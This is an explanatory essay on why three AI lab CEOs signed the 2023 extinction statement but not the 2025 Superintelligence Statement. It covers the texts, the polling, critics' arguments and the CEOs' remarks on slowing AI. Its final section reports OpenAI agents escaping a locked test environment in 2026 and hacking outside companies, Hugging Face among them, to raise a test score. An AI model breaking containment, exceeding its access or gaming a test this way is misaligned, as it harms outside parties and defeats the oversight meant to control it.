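# Why the AI lab CEOs who signed the 2023 extinction statement did not sign the 2025 Superintelligence Statement

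## What the two statements say, who signed them and who was asked

The extinction statement, released in May 2023, says the world should treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority. The Superintelligence Statement, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms every human, until two conditions are met. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run three of the leading AI companies, signed the first but not the second. None of them is known to have publicly explained why he did not sign the second, so every account of their motives is an inference.

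Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, which he runs and which makes the Claude models. Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, which makes Gemini. All three held these posts when each statement was published, so a change of job does not explain why they signed only the first. OpenAI's board did remove Altman in November 2023, but it reinstated him a few days later.

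### The extinction statement, 30 May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published the first statement. In 22 words, the signatories declare that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they set that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement has no addressee, sets no deadline and requires no action from companies or governments. It is hard to think of anything a signatory could do that would plainly breach it.

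The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also had a modest stated purpose. Its preamble says that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI, and that the statement aims to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts take those risks seriously. An opinion is common knowledge when each person who holds it also knows that the others do. A worried researcher who saw the head of OpenAI on the list had less reason to keep quiet.

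Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted more than discussion, and in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) he argued for guardrails, new institutions and an effort as large as the one against nuclear war. His proposals were not part of the one-sentence statement that the signatories endorsed. Hassabis has since recalled that he thought hard before signing even that sentence, and would have liked another about the benefits of AI. He signed because he wanted credible people to contradict the idea that there was no risk.

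The Center listed Altman, Hassabis and Amodei at the top of its notable signatories and confirmed signatures by email or through personal contact. The online explainer *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* is slightly wrong that all the major AI company leaders supported the 2023 statement, because Meta's leaders had not signed it.

None of the three has withdrawn. All of them were still on the Center's list, with their job titles, on 15 January 2026. This is weak evidence that they still agree with the statement, because the Center does not keep the list up to date. It lists Mustafa Suleyman as chief executive of Inflection AI, which he left for Microsoft well before the second statement came out.

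### The Superintelligence Statement, 22 October 2025

The second statement came from a different organisation, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Its president is Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should stay in place until two conditions hold. The first is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and be able to control it, and the second is "strong public buy-in".

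The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence, which many leading companies aim to build in the coming decade, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The organisers used looser definitions elsewhere. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's launch press release, refers to outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, and the organisers told TIME magazine that they meant a system that could surpass human performance on all useful tasks. The preamble's definition is the one to use because it appears directly above the sentence that people signed.

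The institute's website now dates that press release 27 March 2026, but the launch was on 22 October 2025, when the Associated Press and many others covered it.

Some of the coverage blurred the definition further by confusing superintelligence with artificial general intelligence (AGI). SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) said the signatories demanded a halt to work on AGI, and Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* treated the two as the same thing. AGI usually means a system about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks, a much lower bar than superintelligence. The mistake is understandable, since people in the industry use both words for the same goal, as O'Brien noted in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (2025), the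 Associated Press report of the launch. But in a poll published the same week, the institute asked separate questions about "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts, and "superhuman AI", the only one of the two that matches the statement.

The signatories did not ask for a halt to AI in general either. The preamble opens with the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, and the blogger thezvi, who signed, reads the text as leaving ordinary AI development alone. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter. Critics dispute how much research a prohibition would restrict in practice.

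The 2025 statement expresses a different view from the 2023 one, so the CEOs who did not sign it were not refusing to repeat what they had signed before. The two are similar in form, since both are single sentences and both sets of organisers say they want to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who hold a certain view. That view was that the most severe risks should be taken seriously in the 2023 statement, and opposition to a rush to superintelligence in the 2025 one. The 2025 preamble also has the line about benefits that Hassabis had found lacking in the 2023 statement. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety described the 2025 text as the Future of Life Institute's letter, one that builds on earlier letters including the Center's. There is no sign that anyone asked the three men to reaffirm the 2023 sentence, and in October 2025 thezvi was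 still suggesting that someone should ask its signatories to do so.

### The signature counts and the poll

More than 700 people had signed when the Future of Life Institute announced the statement, according to TIME. Within days thezvi counted 32,214 names. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the institute's October newsletter, gave the total as "almost 65,000". By 26 July 2026 the statement's page showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, so about nine in ten had arrived by the time of the October newsletter. In June 2026 the institute's index of open letters showed 134,015 signatures, but that figure may be unreliable because the index also gave the wrong launch date, 22 September 2025.

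The Future of Life Institute released a poll alongside the statement, and three of its results have been widely quoted. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% want nobody to develop superhuman AI, either until it is "proven safe and controllable" or ever. It also reports that 73% support "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, while 5% want companies to develop it "as quickly as possible".

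Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) splits the 64% into the 30% of all respondents who chose "never" and the roughly 34% who would accept superhuman AI once it is safe. Hardin and TIME reported that the whole 64% wanted to wait for safety, but nearly half of that group had chosen a stricter position than that of the statement's signatories, who accept that the prohibition could eventually be lifted.

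The 5% figure has been distorted more. The institute presents it as the share of Americans content with fast, unregulated development, and Tegmark used it in the press release to claim that 95% do not want a race to superintelligence. The pollster's own categories are less lopsided. It classed about 16% as "bought in" to superhuman AI, meaning that they would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible, and another 16% as ambiguous.

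The poll's wording may also have influenced the answers. Respondents read that superhuman AI could "outmaneuver human organizations" and improve itself, and that many researchers thought it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description also covered scientific discoveries and the "enormous benefits" that supporters expect, so it was not one-sided, but the poll's sponsor was about to launch a campaign on the subject. Even with a generous allowance for that, with 16% bought in, superintelligence did not meet the second condition, strong public buy-in, in the United States in October 2025.

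### Who was asked, and who signed

Altman and Amodei did not sign. Dupré's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* lists both among the notable absentees, along with Suleyman, Elon Musk of the AI company xAI, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI and cryptocurrency. Gizmodo listed the same five and reported that the organisers had published comments by these non-signers with the statement. Altman's and Amodei's names therefore appear alongside a text that neither endorsed, which could mislead a hasty reader.

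The evidence that Hassabis did not sign is less direct, since neither outlet mentioned him. But the institute was keen to show support from inside the industry, and the AI company executives it named in its October newsletter were Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang. It is unlikely to have left out the head of Google DeepMind if he had signed. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, a later forum post, urged Hassabis, Amodei and Musk to add their names, which makes sense only if they had not signed.

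When O'Brien asked whether he had approached Musk again, Tegmark replied that he had written to the CEOs of all the major AI developers in the US and had not expected them to sign, which he attributed to competitive pressure. That group includes Altman and Amodei, but it is unclear whether Hassabis received a letter. Tegmark named no recipients, and Google DeepMind is a London laboratory with an American parent, so a letter meant for Google could have gone to Hassabis, to Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, or to both. Whether Hassabis received one matters little in explaining his absence, because anyone could sign on the website and the launch was news around the world.

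The Future of Life Institute also published what became known as the pause letter in March 2023, two months before the extinction statement. Its signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be verifiable, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that they did not explain how. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree to one.

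None of the three CEOs signed the pause letter, and Altman and Hassabis both criticised it. Altman's name briefly appeared on it, but Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute confirmed to Pirate Wires, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that the signature was fake, and Vice reported that nobody from OpenAI had signed. The Future of Life Institute (2023) explained that the letter had leaked before its release and that pranksters had maliciously added names; it then tightened its checks. When the extinction statement came out that May, Fortune (2023) noted that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter now backed the new statement, and that it left out the contentious call for a pause.

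Each man signed only one of the three texts, the 2023 extinction statement, which is the only one that does not call for a specific action.

| Text | Publisher and date | What the signatories asked for | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None signed |
| Extinction statement | Center for AI Safety, 30 May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | All signed |
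| Superintelligence Statement | Future of Life Institute, 22 October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until the two conditions hold | None signed |

In July 2026, Amodei signed Pacing the Frontier, in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026).

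## The explanation that the second statement asks for something different

The most charitable explanation for the missing signatures is that the three CEOs agreed with the extinction statement and disagreed with the Superintelligence Statement. Someone can believe that AI might cause human extinction and still think that prohibiting superintelligence is a bad idea. The argument runs as follows:

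1. People who signed the extinction statement agreed that the risk deserves global priority, but they did not endorse any particular way of reducing it.
2. People who signed the Superintelligence Statement endorsed a particular measure, a prohibition, along with two conditions for lifting it.
3. People who agree that a risk is severe can disagree about whether a particular measure would reduce it, or whether its side effects would be worse.
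4. It is therefore consistent to sign the extinction statement and refuse to sign the Superintelligence Statement.

The only premise that needs evidence is that people who fear the same danger can disagree about measures against it, since the other premises follow from the wording. Some people who dread nuclear war, which the 2023 signatories used as a comparison, want disarmament, while others want a stronger deterrent. People also propose different responses to the dangers of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, argues for a worldwide halt. It lists several other proposals, including government licensing, early investment in defences, a joint global project, and racing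 ahead while slowing opponents down.

The Center for AI Safety drew a similar distinction in its newsletter, describing its own 2023 statement as an attempt to establish a consensus about risk and the 2025 statement as a consensus that comes with a call for action.

People can also sign the Superintelligence Statement without accepting the extinction statement. The 2025 preamble lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security risks as well as extinction. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate from November 2025, Tegmark said the first signatories had many reasons. Faith leaders, for example, worried about human dignity, while Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, worried about workers becoming dependent on handouts.

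### How far the 2025 signatories went

Even the signatories disagree about how much the statement asks for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Hardin's launch press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause extinction. In the same press release, Tegmark said that "experts want to ban it". Another signatory, Mary-Anne Williams, called the statement a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban" in an Asia Times article.

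Williams's description is closer to the statement's wording, which uses the word "prohibition". Russell's makes sense if a developer could realistically meet the two conditions, because the prohibition would then work like the approval process for a new medicine. But the conditions are demanding. One reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met them. A prohibition would probably have lasted for years, because the Future of Life Institute's poll found so little public buy-in for superintelligence.

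The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the 2023 and 2025 statements but not the pause letter, places the 2025 statement between the other two. On this view, its signatories did more than state a priority but did not ask for an immediate pause.

This ranking is right about how much AI development each text would restrict at once, but less convincing about how long the restrictions would last. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) described the pause letter as similar to the new statement, but the pause could have ended after six months, whereas the prohibition has no time limit. For a company whose main goal is superintelligence, an indefinite prohibition is arguably a bigger sacrifice than a six-month delay.

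### What each statement would mean for a training run

Suppose an AI company is planning a training run that needs 10²⁷ basic calculations (FLOP). Its researchers think there is a one in ten chance that the resulting model will be superintelligent.

A chief executive who had signed the extinction statement could start, delay or cancel a training run without breaking any commitment, although starting one with no safety work would look hypocritical.

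A chief executive who had signed the Superintelligence Statement would have publicly called for a law against building superintelligence. The signature would not be legally binding, but it would make starting a training run that might produce superintelligence hard to defend. The executive could still argue that the prohibition does not cover that run, because the statement sets no threshold for how likely a run must be to produce superintelligence. The company would need such a threshold in advance, because the preamble defines superintelligence by what it can do, and nobody can measure that until the model exists. Mowshowitz reads the prohibition as covering anything with a "substantial chance" of directly producing superintelligence, but it is unclear whether a one in ten chance is substantial.

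A signatory who commented on *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, the copy of Mowshowitz's post on the forum LessWrong, thought no such line exists. The signatory argued that nobody can tell which developments will lead to AGI but definitely not to superintelligence, because adding hardware or running parallel copies would be enough to turn AGI into superintelligence, and wanted the prohibition to cover AGI too.

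The Superintelligence Statement doesn't specify who would enforce the ban either. A national regulator could stop a training run in its own country, but the company might be able to move it abroad unless other governments had the same rule.

The company would also struggle to show that it had met the two conditions. "Broad scientific consensus" could mean 60% of AI researchers or 95%. The statement does not specify whether the company's own scientists count, though they would know the most about the model and gain the most from its approval. "Strong public buy-in" could mean a good poll result, a vote in parliament or a referendum, and it could apply to one country or to every country that superintelligence would affect.

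Later proposals fill some of these gaps. Scher and colleagues drafted their international agreement partly to show what the 2025 prohibition could look like in practice. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) described it as a permanent ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises the bill's definitions and penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison.

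| Proposal | Prohibited activity | Enforcer | End of the prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence Statement | Developing superintelligence | None named | When the two conditions hold |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that advances towards superintelligence | A coalition of countries led by the US and China | When developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly after decades |
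| Bill by Sanders and Casar | Developing or deploying AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | A new US federal agency | Never |

The draft agreement would forbid the imaginary run, which is 1,000 times over its limit, as well as much smaller ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agreement would have prohibited training either one. The limit is low because nobody knows how much computing it takes to reach dangerous capabilities, and better algorithms keep increasing what developers can do with the same amount. It is also meant to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

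The US bill is also broad. It would count AI that matches people across many tasks as superintelligence, a much lower threshold than the 2025 preamble's, and it would pause advanced AI development until the new agency had its rules in place.

These proposals make the explanation more plausible. A CEO could share the signatories' aim but fear that any enforceable prohibition would stop far more than superintelligence. Mowshowitz thought that a reasonable prohibition would barely affect AI development for the next few years, because the statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence that soon. But Scher and colleagues, who support a prohibition, proposed a much stricter one.

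### The October 2025 dispute

Dean Ball was the most prominent critic to spell out this kind of worry. He had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, where he helped write its AI Action Plan, and was by then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He called the statement counterproductive and silly, and said any workable version "would not feel nice to sign".

Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes from the thread where Ball explained his reasoning. He argued that nobody can prove superintelligence is safe without first building it, so a ban that lasts until safety is proven would require an approved institution to build it. Ball expected a group of governments to control that institution, and governments already have "militaries, police, and a monopoly on legitimate violence". He concluded that this was "the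 worst possible way to build superintelligence".

Krishnan endorsed Ball's argument when he called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz found this odd, because Krishnan had also said he did not expect even AGI soon, in which case a prohibition on superintelligence should stop very little. That objection does not apply to Ball, who told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was above 80% and perhaps 90%.

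The blogger Scott Alexander then defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people first need to know that others share their concern and can work out specific plans afterwards. He also doubted that a prohibition would have to take the form Ball described, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing.

Ball accepted a comparison with the movement to abolish slavery, but replied that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the "until proven safe" part because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. A permanent ban would be stricter, but his point seems to be that only a conditional ban requires an approved builder.

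Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised because he had assumed that the organisers added the conditions as a compromise to win over people like Ball. Kokotajlo regarded the statement as common sense and agreed that it was not a detailed policy proposal. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball would also have objected to a permanent ban, but in different words.

Tegmark compared the statement with early calls to ban child labour, which people rightly made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence. He preferred practical, incremental work.

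In the debate that followed, Tegmark said that the statement's vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". He argued that once it is clear that most people oppose a race to superintelligence, politicians will have a reason to work with experts to write the law. He also claimed that the law would not need to define superintelligence. Instead, companies would have to persuade independent experts that a powerful system would not, for example, overthrow the US government, much as drug companies have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration.

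Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system, not a ban. He also doubted that it would stay focused on catastrophe, because AI has so many uses that a regulator would come under pressure to block helpful systems for other reasons, such as the jobs they might displace. He expected that by about 2030 some systems would beat any human at coding and legal reasoning and speed up science without posing the dangers Tegmark feared, and a badly drafted law could ban those too.

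Tegmark's proposal weakens Ball's claim that a prohibition would lead to a government monopoly, since private companies would still build superintelligence. But the comparison with medicines is flawed, because drug companies may develop and test a drug before the FDA approves it for sale, whereas the 2025 signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence and not just its release. Tegmark's other example, nuclear reactors, is closer, because a company has to calculate the risk of a meltdown before it may start building. But engineers can do that calculation on paper, and Ball's original objection was that nobody can do the same for superintelligence.

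### Whether this explains the CEOs' decisions

Because the two statements ask for different things, the three CEOs did not contradict themselves by signing only the first, but this does not explain why they did not sign the second. Many people signed both, including Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Emad Mostaque, who signed the extinction statement as chief executive of Stability AI, also signed the 2025 one, so running an AI company does not rule out signing both. However, his company was not competing to build the most powerful models, so he had less to lose than the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

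The CEOs also may not share Ball's objections. Ball told Shapira that the chance of AI taking control of the world and killing large numbers of people was around 0.01%. Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10% to 25%, as Scher and colleagues note. Amodei's figure is at least 1,000 times as high, though it covers a wider range of disasters. Someone who believes his estimate has a much stronger reason to accept the drawbacks of a prohibition, including those Ball describes.

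Amodei's later behaviour fits the explanation better. He signed Pacing the Frontier, so he does not avoid every statement that calls for government action, but that one would not require anyone to stop building anything. Signing it would make sense if he objected to the prohibition in particular, but also if he was unwilling to sign anything that could force Anthropic to stop.

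## The explanation that competition and money kept them from signing

A CEO could agree with the Superintelligence Statement and still not sign it, because signing might hurt the company. Tegmark told O'Brien that he empathised with the CEOs he had written to, because they are "so stuck in this race to the bottom" that they feel irresistible pressure not to let a rival overtake them. He wants to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the US government steps in and stops it.

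Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, also blamed incentives. He told TIME that many of AI's harms come from the "perverse incentive structures" companies face, as firms in America and China compete to build superintelligence first.

Employees of leading AI companies describe the same pressure in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They know this pressure first-hand, but the explanation is also comfortable for them because it puts the blame on competition rather than on their employers.

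### The charge that the first signatures were marketing

Some critics say the CEOs signed the extinction statement because doing so had no downside for them and made their products sound powerful. These critics say the CEOs avoided the Superintelligence Statement because it calls for prohibiting what their companies are trying to build. TIME reports that Altman has called OpenAI a "superintelligence research company".

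The charge that warnings about AI are marketing is older than the extinction statement. In March 2023 the columnist Brian Merchant argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for an executive like Altman. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated the remark on the day the extinction statement came out. It also reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then had a say when lawmakers wrote the rules.

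Wong (2023) made the charge at greater length in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, an article in The Atlantic. The linguist Emily Bender told Wong that talk of extinction makes the product seem "so powerful it might eliminate humanity". Wong considered such talk a tacit advertisement to investors. Wong also thought the warnings protected the companies from later criticism, because executives could reply that they had begged for regulation.

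Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes the technology journalist Natasha Lomas, who pointed out that the signatories had not called for a pause, which would have risked "freezing OpenAI's lead". This was a real commercial concern, because under the pause letter's terms rivals could have caught up with GPT-4 while OpenAI could not train anything better.

Good evidence suggests that the fear was not invented for marketing. Altman was writing about the threat before OpenAI existed, as Wong acknowledged, and Hendrycks told Wong that the executives' signatures could reflect genuine concern. Hinton and Bengio signed without having an AI company to promote. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had plenty to gain from AI hype but played down the danger.

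Marketing also cannot explain why the CEOs signed only the first statement. The 2025 preamble mentions extinction too, and it describes the companies' ambitions in terms at least as flattering to their products, so signing it would have brought the CEOs the same kind of publicity. The difference must be in what they stood to lose by signing the second statement.

Signing the 2023 statement drew some criticism. Bender soon asked why people who thought AI so dangerous were still building it. A CEO who had called for a prohibition would have found that question much harder to answer.

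Harrison Dupré wrote in Futurism that Altman's silence on the 2025 statement was "striking", because he had signed similar letters about large-scale risks from AI. But those letters called for awareness, so they committed him to much less than the 2025 statement would have.

Tegmark has become harsher. In November 2026 he signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in light of Anthropic's public offering. It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised the accusation. The accusation concerns Anthropic's conduct in general, and is only indirect evidence about why Amodei did not sign the Superintelligence Statement a year earlier.

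### Why a race is not a reason to oppose a ban on everyone

Competition gives a company a reason to refuse to pause alone, but not, by itself, a reason to oppose a prohibition that also binds its rivals.

The table below uses invented numbers for illustration. Companies A and B each decide whether to stop or continue developing superintelligence, and a higher number means a better result for that company.

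| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A continues | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B stops, A gets 2 by stopping and 3 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by continuing. A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

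If a government prohibits both companies from continuing, each gets 2 instead of 1, so both CEOs should welcome the law. They can also ask for it while they continue, because signing a statement does not oblige them to stop first.

This conclusion depends on the numbers. Suppose A's chief executive expects to win the race and make a fortune, so that A gets 2.5 when both companies continue. A would then lose from a prohibition, so its chief executive would have a reason to oppose one. Tegmark's sympathetic account fits the original numbers, while the harsher critics believe the CEOs' preferences are closer to the second set.

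Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems reached certain danger thresholds. This does not settle which set of numbers is right, because a company would be reluctant to keep a promise to stop alone under either set.

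### What could still deter a CEO from signing

A CEO who would prefer everyone to stop might doubt that a prohibition would bind China, and could reasonably worry that asking for a global ban would lead to only a national one. A ban that stopped only American companies would put them in the position of A when it stops alone, with a payoff of 0. Axios reported that US labs and policymakers fear losing the lead to China, where freely downloadable models are closing the gap.

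Investors are another deterrent. By July 2026, roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. A CEO who called for a prohibition would have to explain to investors why they should keep funding the work. Some staff might also leave for a company whose CEO still wanted to build superintelligence, although the response to Pacing the Frontier suggests that many would welcome the option of slowing down.

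Signing would also have been politically risky, especially for Amodei. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" a week before the launch, after one of its executives warned about AI. Signing would have given the White House a new reason to attack the company.

Critics could also quote the statement against its signatories for years. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, complains that people have used the pause letter "as a club" against anyone worried about advanced AI, including people who never signed it. A CEO who signed the Superintelligence Statement could expect journalists to bring it up at product launches.

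These drawbacks create a smaller version of the same dilemma. If Altman had signed and the other two had not, only OpenAI would have faced the awkward questions, but all three companies would have shared any benefit from a prohibition. Signing together would have reduced that problem, as it may have in 2023.

### Hinton and the lab employees

Hinton's case shows that doubts about China need not prevent someone from signing. In May 2023 he said he had declined to sign the pause letter because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*). Yet he signed the Superintelligence Statement in 2025. He may have become more hopeful about China, or decided that a prohibition was worth demanding even if unlikely.

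Hinton no longer had an employer to protect when he signed the 2025 statement, but the effect of leaving Google cannot be isolated because his opinions and the text on offer may also have changed since 2023. He left in April 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) quotes him calling a pause "utterly unrealistic" after he had left, so his employer does not explain that objection. At the time he also wanted AI development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety.

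Current employees are a closer comparison. TIME reported that Leo Gao, a member of technical staff, was the only current OpenAI employee among the launch signatories. The Future of Life Institute later wrote in its newsletter that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed, but it did not name them or say how many there were.

These signatures show that people can sign while working at a leading AI company, but they show less about the pressure on a chief executive. Gao signed for himself, and investors would hardly have noticed his signature, whereas many people would have taken Altman's as OpenAI's position.

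Few employees are known to have signed, and the reason is also unclear. Most may have disagreed with the statement, or they may have feared for their careers. Aguirre told TIME that "the beliefs are already there" but people do not feel free to express them. Far more employees signed Pacing the Frontier nine months later, but it made a milder request, AI had advanced in the meantime, and Anthropic's chief executive had also signed.

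### Whether the CEOs should sign by their own values

Malcolm McLeod argued in a forum post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei should sign because they had all said they wanted to slow down or have more time. McLeod saw "not much daylight" between those remarks and the statement. He wanted employees to press their leaders to sign, so that the leaders could no longer dismiss coordination as something that would never happen. He called that belief "awfully convenient" for people with billions of dollars at stake. He wanted Altman to sign too, but expected him to be harder to persuade.

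The best reply came from a commenter who pointed out that people look like hypocrites when they call for collective action they will not take alone. A CEO might sign, continue development because rivals had not stopped, and then be accused of breaking a promise. The commenter wanted the statement to make clear that any commitment would apply only if the world coordinated. People also dislike calling for things they think are unlikely, which makes those things even less likely.

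A sincere CEO might hesitate for this reason, but a public comment could have partly solved the problem. The Future of Life Institute published personal comments from signatories, including Russell. Amodei or Hassabis could have added that his company would stop when its competitors also had to. Some newspapers would have left the comment out, but the CEO could have pointed to it whenever anyone accused him of hypocrisy.

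McLeod's argument is less convincing about the text of the Superintelligence Statement. A CEO could want more time but not support the statement, preferring a temporary slowdown to a prohibition that could last for decades.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct evidence would be any replies the CEOs sent to Tegmark, or internal messages from October 2025 about whether to sign. Without those, the best test is how each CEO responds to other proposals.

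Suppose a prohibition defined superintelligence precisely and created no government monopoly, which would meet Ball's main objections, but applied only to American companies. A CEO who had objected only to the wording of the 2025 statement could support it, but one who feared losing to China could not. If the prohibition also covered China, with reliable inspections, the second CEO could support it too. A CEO who was mainly protecting the company's profits would still refuse.

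Nobody has offered the three men that choice, but their companies lobby on real laws that also bind their competitors. In May 2023, days after asking the US Senate for regulation, Altman said that OpenAI could "cease operating" in the European Union if its AI rules were too strict. After a backlash, he said the company had no plans to leave, Wong reported. Competitors in Europe would have faced the same law, so competition is a poor explanation for that threat. Altman may have had a sound objection to the details, or he may have disliked the cost.

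Mandatory audits are an even better test, because they also apply to a lab's rivals and do not prohibit superintelligence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, had criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat proposals for third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require. The amendments it proposes would be better evidence of its motives than that reply. If OpenAI would accept strict audits under a better-drafted bill, its objection is to the text. If it opposes every version that would be expensive for it, money is the more likely reason.

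## What Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have said about slowing or stopping

None of the three men is known to have explained why he did not sign the Superintelligence Statement. The best guide to their views when it came out in October 2025 is what they said about slowing or stopping AI before then or soon after. By late 2026 all three supported some kind of slowdown, but AI had advanced a great deal by then, and Amodei at least had changed his mind.

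### Sam Altman

In April 2023 Altman complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause. On 22 May, eight days before the extinction statement, he and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a post on governing superintelligence. They argued that trying to stop superintelligence from being built would be risky and difficult, because the benefits are so large and the cost of building it falls every year. They added that even a global surveillance regime might fail to stop it. They suggested that the world could instead agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year.

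Altman already opposed stopping superintelligence when he signed the extinction statement, so he could leave the Superintelligence Statement unsigned without changing his mind.

OpenAI published recommendations in November 2025, about two weeks after the Superintelligence Statement. It wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that the whole field might have to consider slowing down as AI came closer to improving itself. The recommendation on deployment is similar to the first of the Statement's two conditions, but the Statement calls for prohibiting development as well, whereas a company could follow OpenAI's recommendation and still build a superintelligence that it didn't deploy.

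Altman spoke more urgently after OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment in July 2026. The agents hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused training in response. On 29 July he told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable".

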